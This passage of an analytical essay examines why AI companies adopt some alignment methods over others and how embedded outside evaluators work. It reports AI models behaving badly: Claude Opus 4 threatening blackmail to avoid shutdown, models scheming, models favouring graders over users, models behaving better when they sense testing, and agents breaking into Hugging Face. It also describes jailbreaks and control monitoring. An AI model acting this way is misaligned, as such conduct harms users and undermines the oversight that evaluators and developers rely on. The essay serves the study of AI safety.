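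Olah and colleagues at OpenAI set out much of the current approach in 2020, in work on image recognition. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found patterns of activity in one of Anthropic's language models that corresponded to ideas such as unsafe code and deception. Strengthening or weakening a pattern changed what the model did. The researchers acknowledged they had shown only that the technique might become useful for safety.

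Anthropic first reported using interpretability in pre-release testing in September 2025, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers found activity inside the model that seemed to represent the idea that it was being tested. When they suppressed this activity, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. That result was useful because it suggested that ordinary tests could make the model look slightly better behaved than it was.

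The delay for interpretability was about five and a half years from the 2020 work, only a year longer than for RLHF. But RLHF shaped every answer that customers saw, while interpretability was one of many checks at one company. The length of the delay also depends on which paper is taken as the start.

Interpretability has since gained a commercial vendor, Goodfire, which agreed in November 2026 to place researchers at OpenAI. They will use Goodfire's interpretability platform to monitor training runs, debug undesired behaviour and improve alignment, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A vendor like Goodfire has the same reason to promote its method as a drug company has to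 promote a patented drug, even if customers of the finished model never notice the difference it makes.

| Method | Starting point | First known use with a released model | Commercial value to the developer | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 2017 | January 2022 | High, through more helpful models | Strong for user preference, weaker for safety |
| Debate | 2018 | Unclear | Possible later, if it helps train more capable models | Encouraging with human judges, mixed with AI judges |
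| Interpretability before release | 2020 | September 2025 | Indirect | Useful findings, but no large test of whether it catches dangerous models |

The three methods appear in order of commercial value, judging only by how widely developers use RLHF compared with the other two, and roughly in order of evidence. Ramipril and spironolactone both had large trials and prescription records, but no public dataset records which alignment methods each developer used on each model, how much computing it used for them, or whether it dropped any. Companies choose what to disclose, and an unreported method may be either unused or secret, so nobody can calculate an adoption rate from their disclosures.

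### What companies had reason to study

Delaney and colleagues came closest to a systematic count, though they counted published papers rather than adoption. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one of 11 areas, mostly based on its title and abstract. They then asked whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

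| Area | Papers | Commercial reason to fund it |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback, including RLHF and debate | 31 | More helpful models |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirect, since understanding models may help improve them |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Customers can use models for higher-stakes work |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | The company can show that its models are safe |
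| Power-seeking | 3 | Weak, since preventing it might limit useful models |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable answers |
| Safety by design, such as mathematical guarantees | 2 | Weak, since any reward is distant |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Privacy law and fewer embarrassing leaks |
| Model organisms, which researchers train to misbehave for study | 1 | Weak, with some risk of bad publicity and liability |
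| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 | Some, but blame for accidents is hard to assign |
| Control, which limits the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | Small, though it may allow wider use |

The four largest areas accounted for 69 of the 80 papers, or 86 per cent. Delaney and colleagues concluded that companies had little reason to take up three of the neglected areas: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They expected progress there to be slow unless governments, charities or universities paid for it.

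The pattern only partly supports the commercial explanation. Interpretability came second although customers would hardly notice it, and Anthropic produced most of those papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain this better than its incentives do. They deliberately left employees' values out of their analysis. The count misses unpublished work, which may be substantial in robustness because describing a defence can help attackers. It also misses some of DeepMind's research on multi-agent safety because of how the search worked.

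Companies have since moved into some of the neglected areas. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* explains that the researchers had set out to make the model do this and had tried repeatedly. The experiment carried the risk of bad publicity that Delaney and colleagues thought would deter research on model organisms, although the model was not strictly a model organism because nobody had trained it to misbehave. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, on training meant to prevent models from secretly pursuing their own aims, which is known as scheming. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that their joint work also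 showed that, as training went on, models increasingly favoured the preferences of whoever graded them over users' instructions.

Control has advanced too. One form of it uses a weaker, trusted model to watch a stronger one for sabotage. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to adopt control if outsiders showed it was promising. By November 2026, OpenAI had worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, on a stress test of OpenAI's monitoring, and the two had provisionally agreed to a broader one. Control adds little to a product except the ability to use it more widely, so this is some evidence that a method can spread without a large direct return.

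Multi-agent safety fits the pessimistic prediction better. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated, wrote that there were no good ways to understand or oversee many agents working together. None of the 80 papers had mainly addressed this problem, though more research in earlier years might not have solved it.

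### Differences from medicine

Developers differ from doctors in ways that weaken the analogy. The leading companies employ safety researchers who read the literature and often wrote it. OpenAI cannot have forgotten about debate, which its own staff proposed, in the way that a doctor in New Jersey might have forgotten about beta-blockers. Delaney and colleagues add that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding all three companies in their study.

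Alignment methods also have very few potential adopters. The educators who explained ALLHAT could reach only a small fraction of American doctors, but someone with a well-tested alignment method could present it to every leading developer in a few weeks. The larger obstacles are likely to be cost and competition, which promotion can do little to remove. A company that adopts a method with a heavy alignment tax may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each may hold back even if all would be willing to adopt it together.

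Outside pressure can also give a company a reason to adopt a method that doesn't increase sales. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of some general-purpose models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". Such lawsuits raise B in the adoption condition because they make the company pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. Customers and job applicants may also prefer a company with a reputation for care.

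These pressures tend to favour safety features that outsiders can see. A customer notices when a chatbot is abusive or refuses to help with a weapon, but would find it much harder to notice that a company skipped an internal check on whether its model would deceive its supervisors. Delaney and colleagues also warn that companies may design evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass. The quality measure for beta-blockers had a similar weakness, because at first it counted only the prescription at discharge.

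Having safety researchers on staff helps only if managers listen to them. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team it had created to align very capable future systems. In the autumn of 2026, it dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, the dispute could make other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

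### Outside bodies that test and advise

Several kinds of organisation in AI do something like academic detailing in medicine, but they mostly test models and review safety claims. They seldom try to persuade a company to adopt a particular method.

Government institutes are the closest to a publicly funded service. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, free software for building and running model tests, in May 2024, and also tests models for companies. In a survey answer published by Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said the testers of its o3 model included the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the purpose of such testing as checking the company's safety claims and catching blind spots.

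AISI's test of GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, is perhaps the best evidence that outside testing can change a product. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI says it fixed the problem before launch. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final version, so only OpenAI and the testers it hired vouch for the fix.

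The tests themselves need better evidence. In July 2025 AISI criticised much of the research on scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to be sure the results apply outside the situations tested. Evaluators have no trials comparable to those of beta-blockers to show that passing a test makes an accident less likely.

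METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are more like a detailing visit, because they address the company's reasoning directly. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the newer version. METR's comments may have prompted the revision, but the order of events does not establish that. In May METR (2026) reviewed another report's section on AI research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, to the sample size and wording of a survey of Anthropic's staff.

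### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

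Anthropic went further towards keeping the promise. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings.

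| Evaluator | Company | Work and terms announced by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff; can publish without approval, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report; needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Tests models and their alignment; Anthropic pays for the work |
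| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models subvert safeguards; two public reports planned |
| METR | OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Studies the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI published its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will check how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. Critics thought the evaluators had much less access than an employee would. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't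 be enough* (2026) reports that evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that Apollo Research may freely interview only staff whom OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

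Evaluators face the same funding problem as academic detailing programmes. Anthropic pays Faculty directly, and Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing against such commercial ties. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own money. This avoids the conflict of interest but makes the work depend on donors.

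By December 2026 the main public result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so it does not show which alignment methods the company had adopted. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the withheld information could help competitors. Readers therefore cannot check much of the reasoning.

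The promises changed practice in one respect by letting outsiders see material that only employees had seen before. There is no public evidence yet that an embedded evaluator has led either company to adopt an alignment method it would not otherwise have used. Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI, which runs into 2027, is a better opportunity to find out, because it will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their safeguards. If Apollo finds that training does this, OpenAI will have to decide whether to change a process that also makes its products more capable.
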